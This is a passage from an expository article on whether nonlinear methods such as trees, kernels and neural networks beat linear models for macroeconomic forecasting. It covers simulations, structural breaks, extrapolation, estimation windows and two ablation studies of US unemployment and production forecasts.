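| Soft Radial | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Step/U-curve | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Rotated Sine | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

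When the true relationship is linear, OLS scores highest at every sample size and noise level. Its score of 0.32 with 250 observations matches the variance formula for least squares, because estimating six coefficients adds only 2.5% to the noise. LightGBM loses a third of the attainable $R^2$ in the same setting, purely because it has to approximate straight lines with steps. Even with 1,000 observations and little noise, the tree methods still score slightly below OLS.

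The processes that mix linear and nonlinear parts are more informative about economic data. In Friedman 1, for instance, the signal is

$$f(x) = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$$

This process is plainly nonlinear, yet with 250 noisy observations, the realistic sample size for quarterly data, OLS does as well as a random forest. The forest leads by only 0.37 to 0.36 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and by 0.09 in the easiest setting. With 250 observations, it overtakes OLS on the Mixture process only at a ratio of 2, and never does on Product-Log.

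OLS fails badly only where the signal has little or no linear part. Soft Radial is a bump in the middle of the predictors' range, so no straight line fits it, and the random forest easily beats OLS with 250 observations. But a flexible method can still lose in a small sample, even when the signal is strongly nonlinear. Rotated Sine oscillates with the sum of four predictors, and in the hardest setting LightGBM scores 0.01, below OLS's 0.08.

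These results concern the shape of the relation rather than the number of predictors. Six predictors are few enough for OLS to work without a penalty, and the simulated data have no common factors, persistence or structural breaks. The results for trees may not apply to networks, since a network can represent a linear relation directly.

Each figure is an average over ten replications, and Goulet Coulombe's table has no standard errors. On the linear process, the OLS score falls from 0.32 to 0.31 when the sample doubles from 250 to 500, then reaches 0.34 with 1,000 observations, above the theoretical maximum of 0.33. Differences of 0.01 could therefore be due to chance. If the gap between two methods varied across replications with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.01. That is precise enough to establish the gap of 0.10 between OLS and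 LightGBM on linear data, but not to rank methods with nearly equal scores. Goulet Coulombe writes that LGB+ is the only method to beat OLS on the Mixture process in small samples with weak signals. With 250 observations, this holds at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, where LGB+ scores 0.40 and OLS 0.39, but at a ratio of 0.5 OLS leads by 0.25 to 0.24.

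## Which regime changes a flexible model can follow: theory

In Goulet Coulombe's simulations, the relation between predictors and outcome stayed the same throughout. A real economy can change in at least three ways: behaviour may switch with an observable condition and later switch back, a relation may change permanently, or the predictors may move outside the range of the training data. A flexible model can learn the first kind of change from past episodes, but the other two make its forecasts less reliable, however well it fits the past data.

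### Behaviour that switches and returns

Suppose that employment responds more strongly to housing starts when credit is tight, and that the usual response returns when credit eases. Every credit squeeze then follows the same rule, and one nonlinear function can describe them all. The smooth-transition model in Kock and Teräsvirta's survey makes each coefficient equal to $a + d\,G(s_t)$, with

$$G(s_t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-g(s_t - c))}$$

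Here $s_t$ could be the credit spread, $c$ is the level around which behaviour changes, and $g$ sets how abrupt the change is. A logistic hidden unit has the same shape, so a single unit can lower the forecast as credit tightens. To change the effect of housing starts as well, the network has to approximate the product of $G(s_t)$ and housing starts, which takes several units.

If the forecaster knows the switching variable, the threshold is relatively easy to estimate. Kock and Teräsvirta cite a result that, in threshold autoregressions, the error of the estimated threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, whereas the coefficient errors shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Choosing the variable is harder. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, points out that FRED-QD offers an overwhelming number of candidates. With 248 series and 20 thresholds for each, there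 are almost 5,000 ways to divide the sample in two, and a second split raises the number to tens of millions.

There are few past episodes to use in choosing among them. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which publishes the official dates of US recessions, lists nine since 1960. Together they lasted 95 months, about 12% of all months up to mid-2026. The shortest, in 2020, lasted two months, and the longest, from 2007 to 2009, lasted 18. A forecaster in January 1980 whose data began in 1960 had three recessions and 37 recession months to learn from. By the end of 2007, there were seven recessions and 75 recession months.

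Even these counts overstate the information, because months in the same recession share its causes. If the shocks in any two months of one recession have a correlation of 0.5, and different recessions are independent, an average over all 95 months is only as precise as an average over 14 independent months. The equivalent figure is 5 for the data available in January 1980 and 12 for the data available at the end of 2007. In the earlier example, where growth was one point lower under wide credit spreads and shocks had a standard deviation of three points, a separate average for such periods began to improve forecasts at about ten independent observations. By that standard, even the simplest switching model would have made forecasts worse in 1980 and slightly better by 2007. A network that estimates how several predictors' effects change in recessions needs more independent observations than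 that.

The forecaster must also know the switching variable when making the forecast, which rules out official recession dates. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee identifies a peak only some months after it occurs, to avoid revising its dates. A network therefore has to infer the state of the economy from spreads, orders, jobless claims and similar series. With nine recessions to learn from, it can easily pick up a warning sign that fails the next time, as some predictors did after 2022.

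### A relation that changes for good

Suppose now that growth averages 3% for 400 months and 2% for the next 80, with shocks that again have a standard deviation of 3 points. A model that fits a single average to all the data predicts

$$\frac{400\times 3 + 80\times 2}{480} = 2.83$$

which is 0.83 points too high. A window of the latest 80 observations removes the bias but raises the variance of the estimated mean from $\sigma^2/480$ to $\sigma^2/80$, six times as much. The short window is still clearly better here, since its variance is 0.11 and the squared bias of the full sample is 0.69. Yet it lowers the RMSE by only about 3%, because the noise variance of 9 dwarfs both numbers.

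A neural network trained on all 480 months has the same bias. Minimising squared errors pulls its forecast towards the average outcome that followed similar predictor values. If the predictors take similar values before and after the shift, that average includes five months from before the shift for every one after it, and adding hidden units does not change the proportion.

The network can avoid the bias if one of its inputs identifies the new regime. The calendar date would work, and a series that moved with the cause of the change, such as the share of jobs in services, might too. Recent growth identifies the regime much less reliably. If the only input is average growth over the past twelve months, a linear regression lowers the average forecast from 2.83 to about 2.70, and with normally distributed shocks the best nonlinear function of that input lowers it to about 2.68. Twelve-month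 averages are noisy and most of the training data come from the old regime, so a reading of 2% is still more likely to come from that regime.

David Hendry and co-authors have long argued that shifts of this kind explain most large forecasting failures. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, write the outcome as

$$y_t = \theta + \sum_i \beta_i (z_{i,t-1} - \kappa_i) + e_t$$

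where $\kappa_i$ is the mean of predictor $z_i$, so $\theta$ is the average outcome. If $\theta$ falls by one point, every later forecast is one point too high on average until the forecaster changes the intercept. Castle and co-authors call this a location shift. A change in the slopes $\beta_i$ that leaves all the means where they were makes the forecasts less accurate, but they remain right on average.

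Their argument applies even to a forecaster who knew the true relation before the break. Omitting predictors makes forecasts less accurate, but in a stable economy the model still forecasts about as well as it fitted past data. This limits what a neural network can achieve, because approximating the old relation more closely does not prevent the errors that arise when the average moves.

The distinction between a location shift and a recurring regime depends partly on what the model includes. If growth falls whenever credit is tight, a linear model without credit spreads will appear to have a new location shift in every crisis, while a network that uses spreads may fit all the crises with one stable nonlinear relation. According to Castle and co-authors, forecasting a break requires that the break be predictable, that the relevant information exist at the time of the forecast, and that the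 model already use it. These conditions could conceivably be met for credit crises, but they are much harder to meet for a change with no precedent in the data.

### Predictors outside the range of the training data

Even if the economy keeps following the same rule, the next observation may lie where the model has no data. This happens often when there are many predictors. If 130 series were independent and stable, there would be a 29% chance that at least one of them would hit a record high or low in the month after a 770-month training sample. Real series move together, so such records are less frequent, but unusual combinations of ordinary values are also common.

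A model's predictions outside the range of past data depend on its form. Suppose four past observations have credit spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, followed by employment growth of 2, 2, 2 and 0%. The spread then jumps to 8.

| Model | Forecast at spread 2 | At spread 4 | At spread 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with one split at 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Least-squares line | 1.8 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
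| Network with one logistic unit, $2 - 4/(1+e^{-5(x-4)})$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Network with one ReLU unit, $2 - 2\max(0, x-3)$ | 2 | 0 | −8 |

The tree and both networks fit the four observations almost perfectly, yet their forecasts at 8 range from 0 to −8. The tree predicts the average of past outcomes in a group, so it cannot forecast a fall in employment if the training data contain none. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limit. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that this limit can also be useful, because it prevents absurd forecasts.

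They state the same limit for boosted trees, but it isn't strict there. Boosting adds trees together, so if wide spreads and falling orders lowered employment separately in the past, the two combined can produce a forecast below any past outcome. But each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last threshold, so the forecast stops falling once the spread is wide enough. Kernel ridge regression with the Gaussian kernel can also forecast outside the range of past outcomes, but when conditions are far from the data, their similarity to every past observation is close to zero and the forecast returns to its baseline.

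The ReLU network continues the slope of its last segment, which in this example depends on a single observation. If employment growth falls by two points for every extra point of spread, the ReLU forecast is exactly right, while the tree's is far too high. If the central bank steps in and employment falls by only 1%, the ReLU forecast is seven points too low and the straight line comes closest. It is impossible to tell from the data, which cover spreads of 1 to 4, which of these will happen.

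Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In experiments with networks of various sizes, they found that predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data, where a linear regression fit them with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well only if the training data extended in all directions. When one predictor was constant during training, or took values of only one sign, the errors were much larger. A macroeconomic sample in which the policy rate stays near zero for years has a similar gap.

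More data from the same range do not solve the problem of extrapolation. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a parabola with ReLU networks of twelve hidden units. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the range about eightfold, because the networks placed their kinks better. But any such network is still a straight line beyond its last kink, so it cannot follow the parabola there.

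Other activations behave differently. The logistic unit in the table levels off at −2, but this floor is partly arbitrary, since other weights would fit the four observations about as well and give a different floor. Xu and colleagues found that networks with the tanh activation, which is also S-shaped, extrapolated well only when the target was itself a tanh function. The GELU network that Rocha and colleagues measured diverged in both directions, even though GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is flat on one side. A forecaster who chooses an activation function therefore also chooses what the model will predict in a crisis such as the spring of 2020, and usually has no evidence about which choice is right.

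### Shorter windows and lower weights on old data

The simplest protection against a lasting change is to use less of the past. A window with $n_1$ observations from before a shift of size $d$ and $n_2$ from after it estimates the new mean with an expected squared error of

$$\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, analysed this trade-off for regressions and showed that keeping some observations from before the break often improves forecasts. The table applies the formula to the fall from 3 to 2. In the last column, the sample has no cutoff, and each observation's weight falls by 2% for every month of age.

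| Months since the shift | All data | Only data since the shift | Best window | Declining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 (all data) | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 (8 older months) | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.40 (6 older months) | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 (5 older months) | 0.13 |

A forecaster who knew the exact date of the shift would still do better four months later with all 404 observations than with only the latest four. Pesaran and Timmermann found that data from before a break are more useful when the break is small or recent, or when shocks have become larger since. Their analysis assumes that the predictors are independent of all past and future shocks, which is not true of an autoregression.

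In practice, forecasters know neither the date nor the size of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the window by its recent forecasting record, or averaging the forecasts from windows of several lengths. They expect a single window to work well after a large, distinct break and averaging to work better when breaks are small. Declining weights also remove the need to date the break, and their results in the table are never far from those of the best window. But when nothing has changed, they estimate the mean less precisely, with a variance of 0.09 compared with 0.02 for an equally weighted average of 480 months.

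A short window harms a flexible model much more than it harms a simple average. In the least-squares formula from the previous section, 40 predictors add 9% to the noise variance with 480 observations and 103% with 80. That is more than an elevenfold increase, whereas the variance added by estimating a simple average rises sixfold. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window at least two or three times as long as the number of unknown parameters. Regularised models can use shorter windows but lose some flexibility.

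Short windows help a model adapt to a lasting change, but they also discard the recessions from which it could learn recurring behaviour, so it has to extrapolate more often. By NBER's dates, the ten years up to March 2001 and the ten years up to February 2020 contain no recession months, and a recession began immediately after each. A network trained on either window could not have learned how the economy behaves in a downturn and would have had to extrapolate as soon as one started.

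### Intercept corrections

An intercept correction keeps the long sample and adds the model's latest forecast error to its next forecast. If the model still predicts 3 when the true mean is 2, its last error was $-1 + e_T$, and the corrected forecast is $2 + e_T$. This is right on average but includes the last shock, so the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2 = 18$, compared with $\sigma^2 + d^2 = 10$ without the correction. Correcting by a single error improves the forecast only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the shocks. Averaging the last $k$ errors reduces the expected squared error to $\sigma^2(1+1/k)$, which in this example is below 10 once $k$ reaches ten.

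Castle and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with British data. From 2008 to mid-2011, an intercept correction cut the RMSE of an autoregression's one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual GDP growth from 1.65 to 0.98 percentage points. For the unemployment rate from 2009 to 2014, a similar correction raised the RMSE of a two-variable linear model from 0.90 to 1.10, because unemployment had not shifted comparably. These results come from only 14 and 6 forecasts, but they match the theory. Castle and colleagues also warn that a correction can make forecasts worse when regimes recur, because a model that already forecasts a return to normal then corrects twice.

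A simple autoregression can contain a similar safeguard by accident. Its one-step forecast is $\mu + \rho(y_t - \mu)$. If $\mu$ is still 3 when growth has fallen to 2, the forecast is 2.5 with $\rho = 0.5$ but 2.05 with $\rho = 0.95$. Ignoring a shift in the mean also pushes the estimate of $\rho$ towards one, so the old mean loses most of its influence on the forecast.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, estimated an autoregression on monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020. It fitted those years very badly because of the lockdowns, but it forecast 2021 and early 2022 well. When they added seven dummy variables for the lockdown months, the model fitted the past closely but forecast very poorly. One likely reason is that the lockdowns changed the dynamics as well as the level of GDP, and the dummies captured only the level.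 A network flexible enough to fit such an episode closely may also forecast poorly afterwards. The result also helps to explain why autoregressions are hard to beat just after a break.

### Letting the coefficients move

Forecasters can also let the coefficients of a linear model change over time. They commonly model the coefficients as a random walk, $\beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + u_t$, in which the best forecast of next month's coefficients is this month's. This suits gradual, lasting change. But if the effect of credit spreads jumps in every recession, the estimates adjust only after some months of poor forecasts, and US recessions since 1960 have lasted less than eleven months on average. If the coefficients instead vary independently from month to month, Kock and Teräsvirta show that the model is equivalent to a regression with fixed coefficients and an error variance that depends on the predictors,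 so its point forecasts are those of an ordinary linear model.

The macroeconomic random forest, which Goulet Coulombe developed, uses trees to decide when the coefficients should change:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + e_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

$X_t$ holds a few predictors that enter linearly, such as lags of the outcome and two or three factors. $S_t$ is a large set of series that may affect the coefficients, including the calendar date, and $\mathcal{F}$ is a random forest. To grow each tree, the algorithm looks for the variable $j$ and the threshold $c$ that best divide the months into two groups. It scores a group $A$ by the loss of a ridge regression fitted to those months alone:

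$$L(A) = \min_{b}\Big[\sum_{t\in A}(y_t - X_t b)^2 + \lambda\sum_k b_k^2\Big]$$

The algorithm divides the months into those with $S_{jt} \le c$ and those with $S_{jt} > c$, choosing the split that minimises the sum of the two groups' losses. It then repeats the search within each group. As in an ordinary random forest, the final coefficients are averages over many randomised trees. The regressions also give some weight to the months just before and after those in the group, which makes the coefficients less likely to jump back and forth.

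A tree can represent a recurring regime by splitting on credit spreads, or a structural break by splitting on the date. Averaging many trees with slightly different thresholds gives a smooth transition. The forecaster does not have to choose among these forms of change in advance. Goulet Coulombe gives the example of inflation in a country that adopts an inflation target. The first split separates the years before and after the target. A second split divides only the earlier period, by whether output is above or below its normal level.

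The linear part also allows forecasts outside the range of past outcomes. An ordinary random forest is the special case in which $X_t$ contains only a constant, the ridge penalty is zero and neighbouring months get no weight.

In Goulet Coulombe's simulations, the method did about as well as traditional nonlinear models when the data followed the pattern those models assume, and better when the pattern was more complicated. On US data, a version whose linear part is an autoregression almost always beat the same autoregression with fixed coefficients. In the unemployment equation, the influence of forward-looking series such as housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates nearly doubled before every recession, including the 2008 recession, when the model had to predict the change out of sample. But Goulet Coulombe designed the method about ten years after that recession,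 so this result is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time.

The method needs each group of months to be large enough for a regression, which limits how finely the trees can divide nine recessions. The forecaster must also choose the linear predictors before fitting the trees, a risky choice that Goulet Coulombe later gave as a reason for developing LGB+. The forecast coefficients are averages of coefficients estimated on past months, so after a change without precedent, the forest continues to use the old ones until there are enough new months to justify a split on the date.

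## Experiments that change one feature of the model at a time

A neural network may beat an autoregression for reasons other than its nonlinearity. Two studies try to isolate the effect of nonlinearity by changing one feature of the model at a time, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call nonlinearity "the true game changer" for macroeconomic forecasting, while Chi and colleagues find that it brings only "limited improvements".

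### Treating a model like a patient

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues take two models, an autoregression and a factor model, and change one feature at a time. They call the models "patients" and the changes "treatments". Four of the treatments are replacing a linear function with a nonlinear one, condensing the many predictors in a different way, using cross-validation instead of a formula that penalises extra coefficients, and using a loss function other than the squared error. The fifth adds more data by moving from the autoregression to the factor model.

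The combinations make 46 models. Each one forecasts five monthly US series: industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts and the term spread (the gap between the ten-year government bond rate and the federal funds rate). The forecasts are for 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead, and the test period runs from January 1980 to December 2017.

Every single forecast gets a score. For model $m$, variable $v$, horizon $h$ and date $t$, with forecast error $e$, it is

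$$R^2_{t,h,v,m} = 1 - \frac{e^2_{t,h,v,m}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(y_{v,t+h}-\bar y_{v,h})^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of the target, so the average score over all dates is an ordinary out-of-sample $R^2$. To measure the effect of a feature $f$, the researchers take models that differ only in that feature and run the regression

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m} = \alpha_f D_m + \phi_{t,v,h} + u_{t,h,v,m}$$

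where $D_m$ is 1 if model $m$ has the feature and 0 if it does not. The term $\phi_{t,v,h}$ is a separate constant for every combination of date, variable and horizon. It absorbs how hard that particular outcome was to predict, so $\alpha_f$ reflects only differences between models that faced the same task.

Suppose the target has a variance of 4, and in one month the linear model misses by 3 points and an otherwise identical nonlinear model misses by 2. Their scores are $1-9/4=-1.25$ and $1-4/4=0$, a difference of 1.25 in favour of the nonlinear model. The coefficient $\alpha_f$ is the average of such differences. With two models, one variable and one horizon, testing whether $\alpha_f$ is zero amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test.

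### Effect sizes

Nonlinearity raised the $R^2$ for almost every target and horizon, by up to 23 percentage points. The effect was positive and significant at all five horizons for industrial production and the term spread, and at most horizons for the other three series. In average economic conditions, the gain was 5.8 points over all horizons and 9.0 points over horizons of nine months or more, which implies only about one point for forecasts one and three months ahead. A 9-point gain is useful but modest. It would raise an $R^2$ of 0.20 to 0.29, which lowers the RMSE by about 6%.

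More data also helped, especially at longer horizons. The other treatments did little or made forecasts worse. None of the alternatives to the factor model improved on it on average, and methods that keep only a few predictors could make forecasts worse by up to 20 points. Even ridge regression did badly when applied directly to the full set of series and their lags, forecasting unemployment one month ahead with an RMSE about 24% above the autoregression's. A ridge regression on the common factors beat the autoregression by 6%. The strength of the linear competitor therefore depends a good deal on its inputs.

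The choice of tuning method changed the average score of the linear models by less than 1.5 points. Across the wider set of models, holding out the last quarter of the training sample did worse than five-fold cross-validation, mainly because of recessions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on recent data work well in an expansion but fail when a recession begins.

The last treatment used support vector regression, which ignores errors inside a narrow band and counts larger ones in proportion to their size instead of their square. This usually reduced accuracy, again mostly in recessions.

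### Which nonlinear methods produced the gains

The two main nonlinear methods are kernel ridge regression and random forests, which the researchers applied either to past values of the target or to those values plus the common factors. They also used support vector regression with the same kernel. The headline results do not come from neural networks, which the researchers left out of the main experiment because choosing an architecture again at every re-tuning date would have taken too much computation.

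Neural networks appear only in an appendix, as a robustness check alongside boosted trees. One network has a single hidden layer of 32 units and the other has layers of 32 and 16 units, all with ReLU activation. When factors are included, the inputs are 12 lags of the target and 10 lags of each of 12 factors, or about 130 numbers. Each forecast averages five separately trained networks, and the architecture was not tuned. The results resembled the main ones, with larger gains at horizons of nine months and beyond. Forecasts of inflation and housing starts improved most, but those of production and unemployment improved less with networks and boosted trees than with kernels and forests. The study's evidence that nonlinearity helps forecast production and unemployment is therefore weaker for neural networks.

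### Kernel ridge against ridge

The published averages pool many pairs of models. One pair comes especially close to isolating the effect of nonlinearity. It compares a ridge regression on lags and factors with a kernel ridge regression on the same kinds of inputs. Both have a ridge penalty and were tuned by five-fold cross-validation. The table divides the nonlinear model's RMSE by the ridge regression's, so a value below 1 favours nonlinearity. It gives the same ratio for random forests, a looser comparison because a forest has no ridge penalty. The recession rows cover only forecasts whose target month fell in a recession.

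| Target and months scored | Nonlinear method | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all months | Kernel ridge | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment, all months | Random forest | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Unemployment, recessions | Kernel ridge | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Unemployment, recessions | Random forest | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
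| Industrial production, all months | Kernel ridge | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Industrial production, all months | Random forest | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Industrial production, recessions | Kernel ridge | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Industrial production, recessions | Random forest | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

Nonlinearity brought essentially no improvement in forecasts one and three months ahead. At horizons of nine months or more, it lowered the errors for unemployment by 8 to 14%, which is large for this field. The gain for industrial production was smaller and, with the kernel, disappeared at two years.

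The recession results mostly favor linear models, which does not fit the idea that flexible models are especially useful in downturns. For industrial production, the ridge regression beat the forest and beat or matched the kernel at every horizon. Among all 46 models, an ordinary linear factor model gave the best production forecasts in recessions 1, 3 and 9 months ahead, and a ridge regression on factors gave the best ones 24 months ahead. A nonlinear support vector regression was best only at 12 months. Linear models also gave the best inflation forecasts in recessions at most horizons. Unemployment is the exception, with random forests giving the best forecasts from nine months on.

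The test period has only five recessions, totaling 56 months, so one or two of them may strongly influence even a ratio of 1.37. Still, the kernel's failure at short horizons is plausible, because its forecast returns to a baseline when conditions are far from the training data.

The average effect of nonlinearity on industrial production can be positive at every horizon, even though the ridge regression does as well or better one month ahead, because the average includes models that use only the target's own past. The next table gives RMSEs relative to the autoregression for four versions of ridge, all tuned by five-fold cross-validation.

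| Model | Production, 1 month | Unemployment, 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, own lags only | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kernel ridge, own lags only | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ridge, lags and factors | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Kernel ridge, lags and factors | 0.97 | 0.82 |

For production one month ahead, adding either nonlinearity or factors to the plain ridge model improved the forecast, but adding both was worse than adding one. For unemployment a year ahead, the two improvements added up. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would conclude that nonlinearity helps in both cases, but for production a linear model with more data also delivers that gain.

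Goulet Coulombe and colleagues checked their findings in other settings. Scoring by absolute instead of squared errors changed little, except that nonlinear models using only the target's own past lost their advantage. In quarterly data through 2018, nonlinearity significantly improved forecasts of investment, disposable income and the consumption price index, but not of GDP or consumption. A linear factor model gave the best GDP forecasts one and two quarters ahead, and a random forest gave the best two years ahead. In Canadian data, tested from 2000 to 2017, the effect of nonlinearity was smaller, and for real activity it was not significant on average. The researchers note that Canada had no housing bust in those years, which is consistent with their explanation of the US gains but does not prove it.

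### Uncertainty, credit and house prices

That explanation rests on a second regression, which lets the effect of nonlinearity vary with economic conditions:

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m} = \alpha D_m + \gamma' D_m\,\xi_{t-h} + \phi_{t,v,h} + u_{t,h,v,m}$$

Here $D_m$ marks the nonlinear models, and $\xi_{t-h}$ holds indicators such as indexes of macroeconomic uncertainty and financial conditions, and the growth of house prices. The month being forecast is $t$, so the indicators date from the month when the forecast was made. The table gives some of the estimates for horizons of nine months or more, in percentage points of $R^2$. Uncertainty is measured in standard deviations.

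| | All models | Models with factors | All models, last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of nonlinearity in average conditions | 9.0 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
| Change with higher uncertainty | +18.0 | +34.9 | +9.7 |
| Change with tighter financial conditions | +7.2 | +6.8 | +20.3 |
| Change with faster house-price growth | −9.7 | −11.6 | −1.2 |

All of these are statistically significant except the last figure for house prices. In models with factors, raising uncertainty from its average to one standard deviation above it would raise the effect of nonlinearity from 13.5 to about 48 points. The same linear relationship implies an effect of −21 points when uncertainty is one standard deviation below average. Taken literally, nonlinear models would then forecast worse than linear ones in calm times, and a forecaster would want to switch between the two. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend giving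 nonlinear models more weight when uncertainty is high and credit is tight.

The estimates are less certain than their statistical significance suggests. The regressions use up to 228,000 scores, but these come from only 456 months with a handful of stressful episodes. The coefficients also change a lot between samples. For example, the estimated effect of house prices disappears in the last 20 years, although those years contain the largest housing bust of the period. Uncertainty, credit and house prices moved together in that crisis, so a regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

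The researchers find that nonlinearity helps most under stress, but also that its effect is larger in expansions than in recessions. The timing of the forecasts may partly explain this apparent contradiction. A one-year-ahead forecast made in November 2008, when uncertainty was extreme, was for November 2009, when the recession was already over. It counts as a forecast under stress but not as a forecast of a recession month. If many of the gains came from such forecasts, nonlinear models were better at predicting what follows a crisis than at predicting the downturn itself. The researchers did not test this directly, though the recession rows of the earlier table are consistent with it.

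### A network whose shape validation chooses

Chi and colleagues use validation to choose a neural network's depth, width, penalty and activation slope $\alpha$. The options include $\alpha = 1$, which makes the network linear, so the procedure can select a linear model if nonlinearity isn't needed. The main target is the change in the US unemployment rate over the next month.

They forecast the distribution of that change instead of its mean. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that the change should exceed only 5% of the time, so it describes how bad the next month could plausibly be. To estimate a percentile, they train the network to minimise the pinball loss. For the quantile $\tau$ (0.95 for the 95th percentile), a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$, the loss is

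$$L_\tau(y,q) = \tau\max(y-q,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-y,0)$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, an outcome 0.3 points above the forecast $q$ gives a loss of 0.285, while one 0.3 points below gives 0.015. Raising $q$ slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above $q$ and raises it by 0.05 per unit when the outcome is below. The expected decrease and increase balance when 95% of outcomes lie below $q$. At $\tau = 0.5$, errors of equal size give the same loss in either direction, so the best forecast is the median.

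### The complexity index

Networks of different shapes are hard to compare by their penalties, because a penalty that barely affects a small network may flatten a larger one. Chi and colleagues therefore rank models by how much their fitted values move. They fit each combination of architecture $\psi$ and penalty $\lambda$ to the data up to January 1980 and compute

$$r(\psi,\lambda) = \frac{\text{variance of the fitted values}}{\text{largest variance, reached without a penalty}}$$

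The index is 0 when the forecast is a constant and 1 when the model fits the training data as closely as it can. In a linear model with an index of 1, halving all the coefficients would cut the variance of the fitted values to a quarter and the index to 0.25. The index has the same purpose as the effective degrees of freedom of a ridge regression, but it is also easy to compute for networks.

For each index value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the researchers search all architectures and a long list of penalties and keep the combination whose index is closest. The index then summarises depth, width, slope and penalty in a single number. This assumes that models with the same index forecast about equally well, and they report that checks over the full set of combinations support the assumption.

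The index measures how strongly a forecast reacts to the predictors, but not whether it reacts nonlinearly. A model with an index of 0.3 may have a sharp kink or no kink. To isolate nonlinearity, Chi and colleagues repeat the exercise with the slope fixed at 1, which forces the network to be linear, and compare this linear network with one that may be nonlinear.

### Network and linear losses on the test sample

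The table covers the test sample, which begins in 2000. Its first row gives the loss of a naive forecast, the historical percentile of past changes in unemployment. The other rows give the change in loss relative to that forecast, so negative numbers are improvements. The researchers divide all losses by $\tau(1-\tau)$, which makes extreme and central percentiles easier to compare.

| Complexity | 5th pct., network | 5th pct., linear | Median, network | Median, linear | 95th pct., network | 95th pct., linear |
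|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive loss) | 80.7 | 80.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −6.0 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −16.6 | −25.6 |
| 0.2 | −4.5 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −3.8 | −27.5 | −27.0 |
| 0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −3.0 | −27.2 | −28.2 |
| 0.5 | +14.4 | +14.2 | +1.6 | +1.2 | −19.6 | −23.2 |
| 0.7 | +30.0 | +30.3 | +6.5 | +4.5 | +5.1 | −2.7 |
| 1.0 | +66.5 | +59.1 | +27.2 | +7.1 | +28.6 | +27.1 |

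The predictors help most at the 95th percentile. At a complexity of 0.3, the network lowers the naive loss by 27.2 (28%) and the linear model lowers it by 28.2 (30%). Both gains are significant, with standard errors near 12, but the difference between them is tiny. At the median, the best gains are about 6 or 7% of the naive loss and lie within two standard errors of zero. The naive forecast is also a much easier benchmark to beat than an autoregression. These results establish that many predictors together contain a usable warning of sharp rises in unemployment, and that a linear model detects it as well as the network does.

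A forecaster in 2000 could not have known which row of the table would turn out best and would have had to choose by validation loss. For the 95th percentile, this means a complexity of 0.1 for the network and 0.2 for the linear model, which give test gains of 16.6 and 27.0 respectively. For the 90th percentile, it means 0.3 for both, and the network does slightly better, with a gain of 19.9 against 17.1. Allowing nonlinearity therefore brought no consistent benefit, and at the 95th percentile it may have caused a worse model to be selected in validation.

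The bottom row shows the results without the penalty. At the 95th percentile, removing the penalty takes both models from a loss more than a quarter below the naive forecast's to one more than a quarter above it. At the median, the loss rises by 13% for the linear model and by 50% for the network, which depends more on the penalty because a flexible model has higher variance. With a suitable penalty the two models perform almost equally well, so regularisation matters far more in this experiment than the choice between linear and nonlinear.

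Chi and colleagues also forecast the change in unemployment a year ahead and the growth of industrial production one month ahead. In both cases, the network and its linear version produced almost identical forecasts. Chi and colleagues show this in charts but do not publish the losses.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

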